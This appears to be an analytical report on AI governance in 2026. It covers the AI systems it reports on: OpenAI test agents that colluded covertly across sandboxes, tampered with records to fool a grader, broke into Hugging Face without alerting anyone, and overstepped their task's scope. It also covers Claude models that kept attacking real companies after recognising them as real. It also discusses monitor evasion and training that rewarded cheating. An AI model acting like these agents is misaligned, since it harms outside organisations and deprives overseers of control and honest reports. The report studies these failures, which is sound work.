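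Short pauses like these are weak evidence that companies would accept one of a year or more. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* reports that OpenAI had two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, by 19 November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A company that paused in that period could see its competitors moving ahead.

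80,000 Hours gives two reasons to doubt that companies will always stop when they should. OpenAI released Astra even though its testers had said they couldn't tell whether it was safe. Since 2025, OpenAI has also said in its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can't tell a deliberate delay from an ordinary one. Anthropic says it postponed pretraining to improve security and alignment, but they can't rule out that it was also waiting for chips or data. They also can't tell how much progress the company gave up, because a breakthrough in its smaller research projects could make the January training run more productive.

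Embedded evaluators could answer some of these questions. They could read the training schedule, look at what large groups of chips were doing and ask staff why the plan had changed. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's as "somewhat embedded". But evaluators at one company can't see whether its competitors have slowed down, and companies that admit them voluntarily can limit what they see. Bank supervisors have legal powers that voluntary evaluators lack, which is a good reason to put embedded evaluators into law, as Amodei proposes.

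There is also a shortage of people everyone would trust to do this work. *ModelTalk* discusses the "monopoly on trust" held by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the $10 million available to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. A mistake by METR could therefore mislead several companies and the government at once. Inspectors would also need expertise to recognise a hidden training run or judge an exemption for safety work, and many people with that expertise work for the companies they would be inspecting.

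## Whether many separate AI systems can protect against a dangerous one

Enforcing a pause requires everyone to trust a few people, such as inspectors, evaluators and the officials who approve chips. Some people would rather not depend on such a small group and favour distributed defence, in which many separately controlled AI systems and their owners contain a dangerous system or user. If this worked, a stolen or misaligned model would be less of a threat, because it would face many others of similar ability.

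### Spam filters, immune systems and clean air

LeCun expects everyone to have an AI assistant at least as smart as any system that tries to manipulate them. According to Koçak and colleagues' reconstruction of his podcast interview, the assistant would block hostile messages much as a spam filter does. He also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry so fast that nobody keeps a decisive lead. But spam filters are useful despite their mistakes because most spam that gets through does little harm. An attacker could also buy the same assistant and test messages on it until one got through.

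Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, argued more broadly in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* for speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, especially those that need no central authority to decide who is dangerous. Air filtration, for example, works against any airborne germ, a building's owner can install it without anyone's permission, and nobody can use it to attack a neighbour.

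Nouri (2025) proposes a "digital immune system" in *To defend against malicious AI*, an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He thinks export controls and developers' safeguards can't keep up with a technology that is easy to copy, so he wants AI models that learn what normal activity looks like and react when something departs from it. Banks already use such models to flag fraudulent payments within milliseconds. Nouri would extend them to electricity substations, where they could detect abnormal voltages before equipment breaks, and to laboratories that make DNA to order.

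An AI immune system could harm what it protects, just as a biological one sometimes attacks the body. Suppose a grid operator's model examines a million events a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand. It would raise 1,000 false alarms a day, probably far more than there are real attacks. Staff would soon ignore them, and a model that can disconnect equipment by itself could cause blackouts. Nouri wants such systems rigorously tested before anyone relies on them, and hardened against tampering because they would sit deep inside critical infrastructure.

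### Google DeepMind's rules for a market of agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind think AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that are individually less capable than a person. One agent might find a company's accounts, another extract the figures, a third analyse them and a fourth write the report. No single agent could do the whole job, so testing them one at a time wouldn't reveal what the group can do. The researchers conclude that making AGI safe would then be more like governing an economy than aligning a single mind.

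They propose four layers of protection: rules for the market in which the agents trade, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. The market rules are the most original part. Every agent would have a cryptographic identity tied to a legal owner, so that somebody is accountable for its actions. A tamper-proof log would record its decisions. Before accepting a risky job, an agent would have to deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently.

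If cheating earns $10,000 and the overseer catches one cheat in five, the bond has to exceed $50,000 to make cheating unprofitable on average. A bond that size could deter fraud, but it would do little to deter an agent that didn't care about money, and no owner could post a bond large enough to cover a catastrophe.

Other rules would charge agents for harming the rest of the market. An agent that filled a shared database with 95% redundant material would pay a high fee, because it would make searching slower and less accurate for everyone else. A tiny tax on each interaction would discourage agents from flooding each other with requests. Tomašev and colleagues also want safety certificates that let careful agents charge more, since their checks make them slower and more expensive than careless rivals.

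The market would have emergency circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges. A sudden jump in transactions, or a group of agents taking an unusual share of the computing power, could trigger anything from a speed limit to a general halt. Firewalls would divide the market into sections, so an agent that runs code couldn't directly call one that holds private data.

All this assumes a barrier between the market and the outside world. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) uses "permeability" to mean how much influence crosses such a barrier, and points out that a completely sealed market would have no value. Tomašev and colleagues want people to approve consequential actions before they take effect outside the market, but admit that a capable system might manipulate those people or overwhelm them with requests.

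The proposal still needs some central control, because someone has to keep the register of identities and decide when to halt trading. It also governs only the agents that join, and someone running a stolen model would have no reason to register it. It would therefore work better against mistakes and petty fraud by agents that businesses run openly than against a determined criminal or an escaped model.

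### One gap among thousands

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI changes the economics of attack even if it hacks badly. Suppose a successful attack on a small business earns $2,000. A skilled person who spends $500 worth of time on each attempt must succeed a quarter of the time to break even. An agent whose attempts cost $2 each needs only one success in a thousand. Obscure businesses have been fairly safe because attacking them individually cost more than it was likely to earn, and they would lose that protection.

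The defender can't benefit from a low success rate the way an attacker can. If a program has 100 exploitable flaws and its developer fixes 95, an attacker can still use any of the remaining five.

*The zero-days are numbered*, from Firefox maker Mozilla, gives the best reply. Mozilla agrees that attackers have had the advantage until now, because they could spend months of expert work finding a single flaw that automated tools had missed. But it has found no kind of flaw that people can discover and Anthropic's Mythos Preview can't. If that holds generally, a developer can search a program with the model and fix the flaws it finds before release, and anyone who later searches with a similar model will find little. One fix also protects everyone who installs it, while an attacker has to break into each victim separately.

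This reply holds only if the developer searches for flaws first, fixes the ones it finds and gets the fixes to users. A better model may later find flaws that the first one missed, so the developer also has to keep searching. Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to train their own hacking agents inside isolated test networks and use what the agents find to build tools that only detect and repair flaws.

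### Flaws found and flaws fixed in 2026

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April, has tested this at scale. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview and also used it to scan open-source software. By late May, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own products, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). An earlier model had led Mozilla to fix 22 flaws in one version of Firefox, and two versions later Mozilla fixed 271 with Mythos Preview.

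Open-source software has done worse. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for its own scans, which include the work of other Claude models.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports that led to a patch doubled, but the number of reports without a patch tripled. Some of those reports are wrong or repeat earlier ones, so not all of them represent unfixed flaws. Even so, flaws are clearly being found faster than they are fixed.

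Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. The true average is probably longer, because maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then, and the two-week figure can't include the flaws still unpatched. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

Companies fixed flaws in their own code much faster than open-source projects did. Customers of a separate Anthropic product, which used a less capable model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to who does the work. A company can assign paid engineers to its own code, while open-source projects usually depend on volunteers and have to coordinate with whoever found the flaw.

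VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower total of 217 fixes, with only 15 added between 8 September and 2 November, when Anthropic added 11,813 new findings. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the totals differ because VulnCheck counted only entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, whereas the 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. Neither total includes what partners such as Microsoft repair privately. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, as does Anthropic.

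VulnCheck's claims about quality are better supported. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only 17% of the total. Anthropic sent maintainers 5,087 reports, 3,225 of them without that review, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them. VulnCheck says the volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 such reports, confirmed six as minor flaws, and had yet to assess nine.

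False reports take up defenders' time. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) notes that anyone can easily ask a model to find a "problem", but a developer needs much longer to show that it isn't one. Mozilla says its results improved sharply within a few months, through better models and better ways of filtering out their mistakes. KIberblick also runs a small scanning service, which checks every finding before reporting it. It says developers have fixed 80% of the 120 problems it reported. Careful checking seems to help a lot, but it requires skilled people, whom the larger project lacks.

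VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits Anthropic with finding. It takes this as a sign that the danger is overblown. But successful defence would produce the same result, since defenders look for flaws early so they can fix them before anyone attacks.

### The race that starts with a patch

Releasing a fix puts anyone who hasn't installed it in more danger, because attackers can compare the old and new code to see what was wrong. In TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*, Jim Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, calls a patch "a complete blueprint" for an attack.

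A patch protects users who install it before attackers can use it to build an attack. If an expert needs three weeks to build one and most users update within a week, the patch protects nearly everyone, but if a model needs only an hour, nearly everyone is exposed for days. Antipov (2026) reports in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* that Mozilla has seen signs that a model called GLM 5.3 can turn a Firefox patch into an attack on older versions. These signs are weaker evidence than an actual attack, but developers would be unwise to wait for one.

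Firefox moved to a faster release cycle in September (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*). A browser can update itself overnight, but many factory controllers and medical devices can't, and some of their manufacturers no longer exist. A firewall or some other limit on who can reach these devices will often be more useful than a patch.

### Open weights

Distributed defence arguably needs open-weight models such as GLM 5.3. A volunteer who maintains a small but important program can run one without asking a company for access, and nobody else can switch it off.

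The strongest defensive models are not available in this way. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that customers receive the results of scans by Mythos 5 but can't use the model directly. This keeps the model away from criminals, but it also makes the most capable defence depend on one company. In *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150*, Jacobs reports a warning from Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, that many open-source maintainers have neither the access nor the time to benefit. Anthropic has promised $35 million in credits for open-source security, which should help more with finding flaws than with the shortage of people to fix them.

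The drawback of open weights is that mistakes are permanent, because the developer can't recall the copies and, as Zhuo and colleagues point out, has no effective way to update their safeguards. If LeCun is right that breakthroughs spread quickly, they will reach attackers quickly too.

A sensible compromise would be to give defenders a new model first and release its weights after they had fixed most of the flaws it could find. The delay would have to be long. From May to November, maintainers patched about three flaws a day from Anthropic's reports. At that rate, clearing the November backlog would take nearly four years, even if no new reports arrived. Chinese developers, who release many of the best open models, are only six to eight months behind the American frontier by the estimates given earlier. Patching may speed up, and many of the waiting reports may need no patch, but defenders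 probably won't finish in time without much more help.

### Guards that fail together

Many guards, like the payment agent's two email filters, are worth much less if they make the same mistakes. Let s be the chance that an attack fools every system because of something they have in common, and r the chance that it otherwise fools any particular one. With n systems that fail independently apart from this shared weakness, the chance that all of them miss the attack is

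s + (1 − s) × rⁿ

If 1% of attacks exploit a weakness that all the systems share, and each system independently misses 10% of the rest, one system misses about 10.9% of attacks and three together miss about 1.1%. Ten systems would still miss about 1%, and so would a thousand. After the first few, adding systems achieves almost nothing unless someone reduces the shared weakness.

AI systems have a lot in common. Developers train them on much of the same public text, so the 250 poisoned documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in one model might affect several. Distillation makes a rival's model resemble the one it copies. Businesses also tend to choose whichever model is best at the time, so thousands of separately owned defensive systems may run copies of a single model. Tomašev and colleagues say their proposed layers of defense would be robust enough only if failures are "largely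 uncorrelated".

Guards might also help the system they are supposed to watch. OpenAI's agents cooperated in the July attack on Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Copies of one model can cooperate especially easily because they share aims and can exchange information very quickly. Agents may even cooperate without communicating. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high just by watching the market. They suggest searching transaction records for suspicious patterns and hiding the details of the monitoring from the agents.

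A mixture of defences is safer than a large number of similar ones. A company could use models from different developers and add protections that don't use AI, such as a bank's payment limit. A second model can be valuable even if it is worse than the first, provided it makes different mistakes.

### Where attackers can't undo the defence, and where nobody can

Distributed defence is most plausible against fraud, phishing and attacks on well-maintained software. Defenders learn from these attacks because they are frequent, and most victims recover. For example, one of Anthropic's partner banks used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. The main obstacles here are money and staff, which governments and large companies could supply.

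The case is weaker for disinformation. Nouri wants AI to detect fake images and coordinated accounts but concedes that current tools aren't keeping up. A personal assistant could warn its owner about a fake image but couldn't stop other people from believing the image is real.

Engineered pathogens are much harder to defend against, because human bodies can't be patched like software. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and British regulators approved the first fully tested vaccine that December. If AI cut that time to 14 weeks, an outbreak that began with 100 cases and doubled every week would still reach about 1.6 million cases by the time a vaccine was approved, and people would still have to make and deliver the vaccine.

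Prevention would be better, but a single gap can defeat it. Nouri wants AI to compare every DNA order with a database of dangerous sequences. An attacker could get around this by finding one supplier that doesn't check, or by using a design that resembles nothing in the database. Indoor air filters would work even against new designs, because they remove germs whether or not anyone has identified them, but refitting enough buildings would take many years. Until then, openly releasing a model that could help design a pathogen would be far more dangerous than releasing one that finds flaws in browsers.

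Whether many AI systems could prevent a loss of control depends mainly on how far ahead the dangerous one is. Many systems of similar ability, with different origins and control of most of the world's computers, might well stop one that misbehaved. This is plausible if progress is gradual, as LeCun expects. If one system improved much faster than the rest, their number wouldn't help much, just as a crowd of amateurs would struggle to beat a chess grandmaster. The other systems would also have to keep acting in people's interests. Developers can begin to test that now by planting a misbehaving agent among others from several companies and measuring how often the others report it.

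## Whether the 2026 incidents were preventable

In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found an unapproved way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, but none tried to tell a person. Most of the agents were copies of one model, so the incident is weak evidence about how agents from different companies would behave. It is much better evidence about how containment fails, because both OpenAI and outside investigators have described it in detail.

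### How the agents came to attack Hugging Face

OpenAI gives its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give an outside view in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They work for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, and spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning.

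OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI gave the tasks to tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer). The agents had no direct internet access and were supposed to work separately. But they could all fetch software from the same package server, which could reach the internet.

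Many of the tasks were probably impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an unsolved task left a note on the package server asking for ideas. Other agents found it and replied, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

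Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted it and received full marks. But some agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the grader would also check how they got the flag. The agents spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version didn't have. They divided up the work, and some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others.

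They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this imagined grader worked. On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online. The next day, a Saturday, agents used previously unknown flaws to enter the company's production systems. They ran code on dozens of servers and copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of other data. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend may have slowed the company's response.

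Wijk and colleagues looked at the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began. More than 90% soon joined it. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". A few refused, and one called the hacking "clearly unethical". Only three to six agents considered alerting a person. Some decided it wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. Developers could at least remove the second obstacle by giving every agent a simple way to report a problem.

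### Two months of warnings

OpenAI's staff had several chances to discover what was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The table follows the chronology in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not grasp the board's significance |
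| 27 June | A security alert led responders to ExploitGym agents using the package server to communicate | On-call staff advised that the test run could continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the package server | They took the server offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known flaws; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
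| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff stopped the tests and connected the agents to Hugging Face the next day |

The alert on 27 June is the most damaging part of this record, because responders had found the message board two weeks before the break-in and so had a concrete lead. Stopping that run would not necessarily have prevented the July attack, which came from agents that OpenAI launched later. But staff might have learned from a proper investigation that agents were cooperating across sandboxes, and the rebuild on 5 July would then have addressed that cooperation as well as the server's flaws.

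OpenAI already had monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But the company made the claim after studying this incident and improving its monitors. Wijk and colleagues could not assess those safeguards under the terms of their agreement with OpenAI.

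An earlier page would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes this point. In June, the run continued because nobody thought there was enough reason to stop it. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity by default unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

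### What the training had rewarded

The monitoring failures explain why nobody stopped the agents, but OpenAI traces much of the agents' behaviour to training. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. During training, the model sometimes earned high scores by cheating. In one case, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

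OpenAI also found that agents had occasionally left each other notes during training when they were supposed to work alone. It thinks the agents were generalising from legitimate training in teamwork. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. By July, OpenAI had a model that rarely gave up, had learned that cheating could work, and tended to look for collaborators.

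This is evidence that developers can't yet choose a model's aims precisely. OpenAI wanted its agents to persist and work together, and they did so in circumstances where it was harmful. But the problem is more ordinary than this may suggest, because faulty training tasks had rewarded the bad behaviour. Developers can repair those tasks and reward agents for saying that a task is impossible, as OpenAI now plans to do, though Christiano's warning about penalising cheating still applies.

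The explanation comes almost entirely from OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry would need to establish whether particular training runs caused the misconduct and whether the developer's remedies would fix it. METR says this could take weeks or months. Wijk and colleagues had six days, and their remit didn't include training. They also had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it, although copies of the model had taken part in the attack. They saw no sign that it lied, but they couldn't rule that out.

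### Anthropic's three break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 test runs. Six of them had led to break-ins at three real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed.

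All six runs used test environments from Irregular, a company that helps AI developers evaluate their models. Anthropic told each model that it was in a simulation without internet access and should find a flag by hacking into another machine. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the internet connection was live. The models therefore didn't need to escape the test environments, and they got into the organisations' systems with basic methods such as guessing weak passwords.

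They reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the company's systems were real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. In its reasoning, it noted early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. Mythos 5 used credentials from that company to get further into its systems.
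- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. That is a fair description of the Mythos 5 and research-model incidents, though Anthropic concedes that Mythos 5 went to unreasonable lengths. For example, it tried to raise money for a phone number so that it could register an email account. The description is too generous to Opus 4.7, which reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise in only two of its four runs.

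The most recent model behaved best, which might mean that newer models are better at recognising limits. Anthropic rightly warns against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the three models faced different situations. The research model had also broken into a company before it stopped.

### Other cases, and outages without a known cause

In August, the UK AI Security Institute also reported unsanctioned behaviour by agents during its cyber tests. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI later said that incidents involving the institute and Irregular were separate from the July attack. If so, one badly configured package server can't explain all of this year's incidents.

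In September, an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI had announced tighter network controls the month before. It had said that some of its research systems still needed upgrades, so the incident doesn't prove that the new controls failed.

The network outages of November 2026 don't belong with these cases unless investigators establish that AI caused them. Faulty updates, damaged cables and human attackers also cause outages, so an outage in a year of AI incidents is not evidence of an AI attack.

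The table compares the cases for which the cause is clear enough to discuss.

| Incident | What happened | Barrier that failed | Would established practice probably have stopped it? | The model's own conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym tests, July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Network isolation, then the response to alerts | Probably, if the package server had had no internet access | Agents recognised that the attack was out of scope, recruited each other and told nobody |
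| Anthropic's test of Opus 4.7 | The model took credentials and reached a company's data | The internet connection was open and nobody checked it | Almost certainly | It continued after recognising that the target was real |
| Anthropic's test of Mythos 5 | A malicious package ran on 15 systems | The same | Almost certainly | It talked itself out of correct suspicions |
| Anthropic's test of a research model | The model broke into a company's application | The same | Almost certainly | It stopped, but only after breaking in |
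| OpenAI's training run, September | An agent got past internet restrictions | Network restrictions | Uncertain, because OpenAI was already strengthening them | It worked around a limit |

All of these incidents happened in tests or training, where developers often turn safeguards off. In hacking tests they have a good reason to, because they can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses. But they then rely almost entirely on containment to prevent incidents. OpenAI found that its model could be more than 100 times less likely to attack out-of-scope systems when it ran with the instructions and software that customers get.

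A hundredfold reduction might not have prevented the attack. If each of the 700 attackers had been a hundredth as likely to take part, about seven would still have joined. The number might have been lower, because agents drew each other in and a smaller group would have recruited fewer. But one agent was enough to find the credentials, and one was enough to get code running on Hugging Face's servers.

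### Excess access or misaligned agents

Eric Capuano, who directs security monitoring at Black Hills Information Security, told Global Security Mag that the July attack involved an agent with "too much access, too little scoping, and nobody watching the logs". He said security teams have seen the same failure with human contractors, and that AI adds speed and volume. He recommends much the same measures as those used with the payment agent, including a closed network.

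The Cloud Security Alliance similarly blames a single shared service with broader access than it needed. It adds that the individual steps, such as installing a package or looking up a credential, looked ordinary, so the attack could be seen only by examining the whole sequence.

This reading explains Anthropic's break-ins almost completely. None of them would have happened if either company had tested the internet connection before starting. The reading also explains much of the July attack, but Capuano simplifies what went wrong. Someone did look at the logs on 27 June but misjudged them. The agents' network was also closed in the ordinary sense, and they got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the one service they could reach. Limiting that service would still have been the right remedy. If OpenAI had loaded approved packages onto a server with no internet connection, the agents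 could not have reached the internet through a flaw in that server.

Capuano leaves out how much the agents differed from human contractors. A contractor who can't finish a job usually tells the client. It is hard to imagine 700 contractors breaking into another company together, many of them aware that they shouldn't, without one contacting a manager. Better permissions would have limited what the agents could do, but would not have made them more willing to stop or ask for help.

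Amodei bases his argument on that willingness. He accepts that the July attack did little economic damage, but argues that a more capable group of agents with the same misalignment could have been catastrophic. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also warns against treating the incident as one company's mistake, because similar but milder incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

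Amodei is right that small losses are a poor measure of the danger. A system that attacks outsiders to get a better score will do more harm as it gets better at attacking. But his forecast assumes that the agents will become more capable while neither their training nor their containment improves enough to stop them. That could happen if capabilities advance very fast, though we can't tell how likely it is from the July attack alone. He presents the timescale as a worry and doesn't calculate it.

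He also calls the agents a "fanatically devoted collective", which makes them sound more united than they were. They overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. Many of those that sacrificed their chance of passing believed they had already lost it. Agents tampered with records to deceive the automated grader, and Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in about 7% of the transcripts, mostly in small trials. The investigators found only rare and weak evidence that agents wanted to hide from people. The agents' behaviour was closer to that of a large group of students cheating in an exam and breaking into the examiner's office to find the marking scheme than to a plan to seize power.

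That comparison is only partly reassuring. As MIRI's argument predicts, the agents sought credentials, administrator access and allies because these were useful for a narrow goal. Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that an agent may work around monitoring to remove an obstacle, without being hostile to anyone. He therefore wants companies to put monitoring systems where agents can't see or reach them. This security remedy works even if the problem is, as Amodei would say, one of alignment.

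Capuano has the better case on the narrow question of whether people could have prevented these incidents. The necessary measures were mostly old ones that cost little compared with training a frontier model. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which have some of the most skilled staff in the industry, still didn't take them in time. A forecast that relies on companies always applying good security needs to allow for such lapses, and for agents that find new flaws faster than staff can close them, which began to happen in July.

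### When models recognise a test, or think they do

Developers could become more confident in a model if it behaved well in tests of many tempting situations. But good results are weaker evidence of how a model will behave in ordinary use if it can recognise tests, as Astra often can, and behaves better in them.

Suppose a model behaves well in all 300 tests it is given. This would normally suggest that it misbehaves less than about 1% of the time. But if it recognised half of the tests and always behaved well in those, only the other 150 results count, and the true rate could be nearly 2%. If it recognised 270, only 30 count, and the rate could be almost 10%. Developers usually don't know how many results to discard, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

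Anthropic's incidents involved the opposite mistake. Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. It had been told to attack a simulated target, so believing it was in a test made its behaviour worse. A criminal could try to exploit the same confusion by telling a model that a real company is part of an exercise. Training a model to recognise tests more accurately might prevent such mistakes, but it would also make the results of later tests harder to trust.

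More realistic tests and evidence from real use would help. The July attack was unusually informative because the agents didn't seem to expect anyone to read their reasoning. One wrote that their thoughts "aren't necessarily logged". Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their written reasoning, which gives them little incentive to disguise it.

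One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get. OpenAI's new monitoring depends heavily on models continuing to write down their intentions, and Astra already does this less when told that someone is reading. Alerts based on actions, such as connecting to a server that an agent has no reason to contact, would still work if the written reasoning became useless.

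## How claims of inevitability shape policy

Three years before the attack on Hugging Face, American senators were already discussing whether AI could be stopped, and some thought it couldn't. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studies six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach classified the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped short passages from about 15 hours of testimony into themes. Three beliefs kept coming up: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies serve the nation's values by building it.

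### The genie and the gold rush

Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", since the algorithms are public and anyone can send software around the world. Senator Cory Booker said there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of the pause that some experts wanted, "I don't think it's going to happen." Two witnesses at the hearing where he said this, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter calling for a pause.

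The three remarks express different beliefs, though Leach treats them as the same. Dally was talking about software that people had already published, so his remark is little evidence about whether governments could prevent the training of a larger model. Blumenthal made a political forecast, then compared AI to a gold rush with too few law enforcers, which sounds more like a complaint about missing rules than an argument against them.

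Leach also claims that the logic of inevitability had a "direct impact" on how senators saw their role. A thematic analysis can show which ideas recur, who voices them and what they use them to argue for, but not whether one person's words changed another's mind. Booker talked about the genie at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have picked it up from Dally's testimony. Both may have been repeating a cliché, or Dally may have been telling senators what they already believed. To show influence, a researcher would need something like drafts of a bill from before and after its sponsor met the companies.

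Leach illustrates each theme in the study with quotations but doesn't report how often it appeared. Leach also describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but counts ten of 16 in one place and gives a total of 21 witnesses in another. If the total is 21, those ten are slightly under half.

Leach points out that industry witnesses called AI unstoppable but also warned that the wrong law could stall it. IBM's Christina Montgomery, for instance, wanted "precision regulation" that would not hinder innovation. The two claims are consistent if a law would slow American companies while foreign ones carried on. In that case, AI is inevitable only because foreign rivals will keep developing it, and companies and the White House have since made the claim on those grounds.

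### Safety promises that depend on rivals

In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy in which it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it could keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026, it dropped the implied promise to pause even if its competitors didn't. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company blamed a "collective action problem". It argued that if one company stopped to improve its safeguards and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

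Anthropic withdrew a promise because of a forecast about its rivals. It conceded that the situation it forecast "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect that July, kept the same wording.

Anthropic's promise to pause had always been weaker than it looked. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI explain that the 2023 version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor. The next version widened the exception to cover any rival about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

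Williams and Freund report another of Anthropic's reasons, unrelated to its rivals. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a capability threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a halt, so the company had an incentive not to admit it. The new policy requires Anthropic to publish regular risk reports and lets it say openly that a risk is too high even when it decides to proceed. Williams and Freund came to prefer this to a promise the company wouldn't keep, but they point out that a report of unacceptable risk would attract much less attention than a halt and might not lead governments to act.

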